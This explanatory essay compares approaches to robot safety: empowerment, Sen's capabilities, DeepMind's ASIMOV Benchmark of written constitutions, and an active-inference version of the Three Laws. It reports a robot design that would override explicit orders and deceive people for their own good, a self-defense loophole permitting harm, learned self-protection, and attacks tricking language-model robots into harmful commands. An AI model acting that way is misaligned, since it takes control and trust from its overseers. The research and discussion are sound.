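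The closest concept to empowerment in philosophy is probably capability, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed from 1979 onwards. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a person has reason to value. Sen compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, but the person fasting could. The two may be equally undernourished, but they differ in capability and in empowerment. This gives a robot that uses empowerment an advantage over one that considers only how people end up.

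Sen and the empowerment formula disagree about which opportunities count. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu considered how to rank menus of options by the freedom of choice they offer, and started from three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more.

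They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts the options. When outcomes are certain, empowerment also ranks situations this way, counting distinguishable sensor readings as the options. Anyone with only one possible outcome scores 0 bits, whether strapped into a fairground ride or a crashing car.

Sen rejected the counting rule. He argued that a choice among three terrible options gives a person less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones, because freedom depends on how the person values the options. Both sets have an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because the formula doesn't include the person's values, which is also why a robot can calculate it without asking about them. The goal-based measures of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are somewhat closer to Sen's view, but they require someone to specify which goals a person might have.

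### Asimov's laws as a prompt

Salge and Polani turned to empowerment partly because no robot in 2017 could follow rules written in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote roboticists explaining in 2009 why they could not build in Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Their team at Google DeepMind put the laws, in English, at the start of the instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles text and images. They call any such list of rules a constitution.

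To test these lists, the team built a set of questions called the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some questions begin with a photograph of a home or office. An image generator added a hazard to the photograph, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and Gemini then wrote sensible and dangerous instructions to go with it. Other questions draw on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and a third group poses dilemmas. Human raters voted on which instructions were undesirable. The model's score is the share of cases in which it agreed with the raters.

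Each constitution went through two rounds. In the normal round, the model judged whether an instruction violated its constitution. In the adversary round, an extra prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly. Any agreement with people in this round should come from the rules rather than the model's own sense of right and wrong.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) applied the method to fiction. They had a language model recall scenes from 824 films, books and other works in which a machine made a decision, and then invent alternatives. Three people labelled the answers to 51 of the questions, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

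| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by the model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Best generated list (a different one for each test) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Random answers | 53.0% | 51.2% | 52.4% | 51.3% |

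"Best" here means the highest average of the two rounds. The two tests overlap, because the ASIMOV Benchmark includes a set of science-fiction dilemmas.

When the model applied Asimov's laws on the science-fiction test, it agreed with people on 172 of 189 answers. The machines in the original stories had made acceptable choices only 21.2% of the time. But the first row of the table is a poor baseline, because a model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was desirable. The ASIMOV Benchmark includes a fairer baseline, a one-line constitution called "You Decide", for which the model answered the same question about violations as it did for Asimov's laws. With this constitution, the model scored 76.1% in the normal round and 29.9% in the adversary round. Asimov's laws improved on those scores by 9 and 35 points.

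Much of the normal score comes from the model itself. A constitution that only told the model to do what is best for humanity scored 91.0% on the science-fiction test, the same as the Three Laws. In the adversary round its score fell to 44.4%, compared with 70.9% for the laws. Asimov's wording apparently carries some guidance that a model can use even when its own judgement is inverted. Adding the laws made little difference on the questions about injuries, which the team also tested with GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement fell from 89.7% to 87.6% with Gemini and rose from 90.6% to 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo.

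In these tests, a model judges an action by answering questions about it and does not have to carry it out. Counting only unanimous answers favours easy cases, there were only three raters, and the model already knew the stories. One of the six works behind the labelled questions was "Runaround". Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old by late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. They still refute the claim that a machine cannot connect a sentence like the First Law to a described or pictured situation.

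### What is left of the case against words

The objection from perception has lost most of its force since 2017, when Salge and Polani could reasonably doubt that "harm" would ever correspond to anything in a robot's sensor readings. Gemini has since recognized potential harm in a live video test. It looked at a table through a webcam while somebody told it to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. It put the chance of a violation at 0% when the board held a banana and at 92% when the board held a human hand, citing a rule against harming living things in the second case.

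Written rules can still be ambiguous. On another occasion in the same test, the model objected to cutting the banana because of a rule to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the first objection a lapse in common sense and the second a moral judgement on which people disagree. They accept that no constitution can cover every case and that a model needs common sense to interpret one.

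Loopholes also remain. One rule that the model derived from a play about a robot uprising forbade violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which would let a robot hurt people to save itself. The researchers had the model look for such problems and amend its own rules, and it closed this loophole. It also rewrote the First Law to minimise harm, because a robot following the original strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery.

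Amending Asimov's laws had mixed results. After one amendment, the model got nine more answers right in the normal round of the science-fiction test and 49 fewer in the adversary round. On the ASIMOV Benchmark, one, two, five and ten rounds of amendment all lowered the average score of the Three Laws. A plausible reason is that "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement than "do not injure", although the researchers did not test this. They suspect that specific rules hold up better in general. For instance, a rule against leaving a fenced area requires no view about what is good.

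The generated lists did better than Asimov's laws partly because they were very long. The best one on the ASIMOV Benchmark has 128 rules and about 298,000 characters. A robot that had to read the whole list before every decision would be slow, and few people would check it line by line. A list of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters came within two points of the best list's average.

Language also made it possible to talk a robot out of its rules, a weakness the 2017 paper did not dwell on. Other researchers had already tricked several robots controlled by language models into accepting harmful commands. Sermanet and colleagues took seven such commands for a self-driving car and had a second model check them against a constitution. The model judged five of the seven correctly when given Asimov's later set of four laws, while a model with the same additional prompting but no constitution judged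 all seven correctly. Seven cases are too few for a ranking, but they give no sign that Asimov's wording helps against this kind of attack.

An empowerment calculation contains no words, so nobody can argue with it in this way, but an attacker could still deceive the robot's sensors or its forward model. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. If the robot has only the false description, no constitution will stop the delivery, and a robot computing human empowerment would not foresee the explosion either.

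Written rules also give a robot less initiative than empowerment does, and Salge and Polani required initiative of any replacement for the Three Laws. DeepMind's constitutions are used mainly to reject proposed actions, although the model can suggest a correction, such as turning off a stove before leaving the kitchen. A designer could combine the two approaches by using written rules to exclude some actions, such as those that cause pain or violate privacy, and using empowerment to choose among the rest.

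### The Three Laws from active inference

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, sketch a version of the Three Laws that, like empowerment, does not rely on words. It is based on active inference, a theory of how brains and other systems perceive and act. In this theory, an agent has a model of the world that gives a probability to everything it might experience. The model also expresses preferences, because it describes how things should go from the agent's point of view. The agent acts to bring about experiences to which the model gives a high probability.

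Harm then has a simple definition. If d is what a person has experienced and P(d) is the probability that the person's own model gives it, then

harm = −ln P(d).

The unit of harm is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An experience with a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.1 nats of harm, and one with a probability of 0.01 counts as 4.6. Well-being is the same quantity with the opposite sign. To estimate it, a robot has to work out the person's model from what they do and perceive.

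For the First Law, the robot chooses the action with the lowest value of

G = risk + ambiguity.

Risk measures how far the robot's prediction of harm to the person is from the designer's preferred distribution, in which low harm is likely and high harm unlikely. Ambiguity measures how poorly the robot's observations would reveal the person's state. The ambiguity term gives the robot a reason to ask how the person is before acting.

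The robot's choice can depend heavily on the preferred distribution, as a constructed example shows. Suppose harm is either low or high, the robot can observe both equally well, and the designer's preferred distribution gives low harm a probability of 90%. An action that makes high and low harm equally likely has a risk of 0.51 nats. An action that removes the danger has a risk of 0.11, and one that leaves a 10% chance of high harm has a risk of 0, because it matches the preferred distribution. The robot would therefore choose to leave the person in some danger rather than remove it. If the designer raises the preferred probability of low harm to 99.9%, the safe action has the lower risk, at 0.001 against 0.37.

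The other two laws should follow from the first. Disobeying people surprises them, which counts as harm, so a robot would learn to obey. It can prevent harm only while it exists, so it might learn to protect itself. This resembles Salge and Polani's conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon could maximise only human empowerment. Da Costa and colleagues do not mention empowerment in their review of related work on alignment, which suggests that the two lines of research had had little contact. Tomáš Gavenčiak later co-wrote the 2026 paper that compares empowerment with goal-based measures of human power.

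Defining harm as surprise handles some cases that empowerment misses. A pinch or an insult counts as harm if the person's model makes it improbable. But a prisoner who has spent ten years in a small room may expect nothing else, so staying there would count as little harm. Sen raised this problem against theories that measure well-being by satisfied desires, since people in lasting poverty often learn to want less. The prisoner's empowerment would still be low, provided the robot calculated it over a long enough period for the prisoner to reach the walls.

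Da Costa and colleagues warn that their robot would do what it calculated to be best for people even if they explicitly ordered otherwise, and that it might deceive them for their own good. They suggest limiting what such robots can do until the robots understand people well enough. When several people are present, someone must also choose how to combine their levels of harm, which Da Costa and colleagues call a complex ethical and societal question. They offer no experiment on the laws and say that putting them into practice beyond toy examples is a long way off. For now, their proposal is less developed than empowerment, which has been simulated.

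### What official bodies ask for

Governments have meanwhile continued to write rules in words for the people who make robots. China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). The guidelines are a reference for research institutions and researchers, according to Gu (*智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, 2026).

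According to one passage that Gu summarises, developers should respect human life and people's ability to make their own decisions, and robots must not harm human life. This comes close to both Asimov's laws and Salge and Polani's proposal. Much of the rest, including the rules that robots must carry clear markers and must not pass themselves off as human, resembles the British principles of 2010. In *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, Liu (2026) reports that Li Tao of Nankai University said humans bear the final responsibility and that supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene.

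The guidelines' most specific demands concern human control and emotional attachment. People must always be able to pause, adjust or terminate a robot's operation, according to *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, a Global Times article illustrated with a still from the film *I, Robot*. If a robot keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory, its developers must watch whether the learning weakens human oversight and specify when a person must confirm a decision. Developers of companion robots may not set longer use or stronger emotional attachment as an optimisation goal.

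Two days later, another ministry proposed a mandatory standard for humanoid robots. Global Times reported in *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* that users would be able to switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch and would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The proposal was open for comment until 9 December and had not taken effect, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent*.

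Empowerment would help a developer with only part of this. Human empowerment gives a robot some reason to leave people's decisions open, but no reason to avoid making them emotionally dependent on it. A lonely person who talks to a robot all day may still be able to do everything they could before. Transfer empowerment at least does not reward long use, since it measures how much a person could influence the robot, not how often they do.

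Robot empowerment is hard to reconcile with the Chinese guidelines' rule on stopping, so a developer who wanted to follow the guidelines could leave out robot empowerment or keep the stop independent of the robot's planning software.
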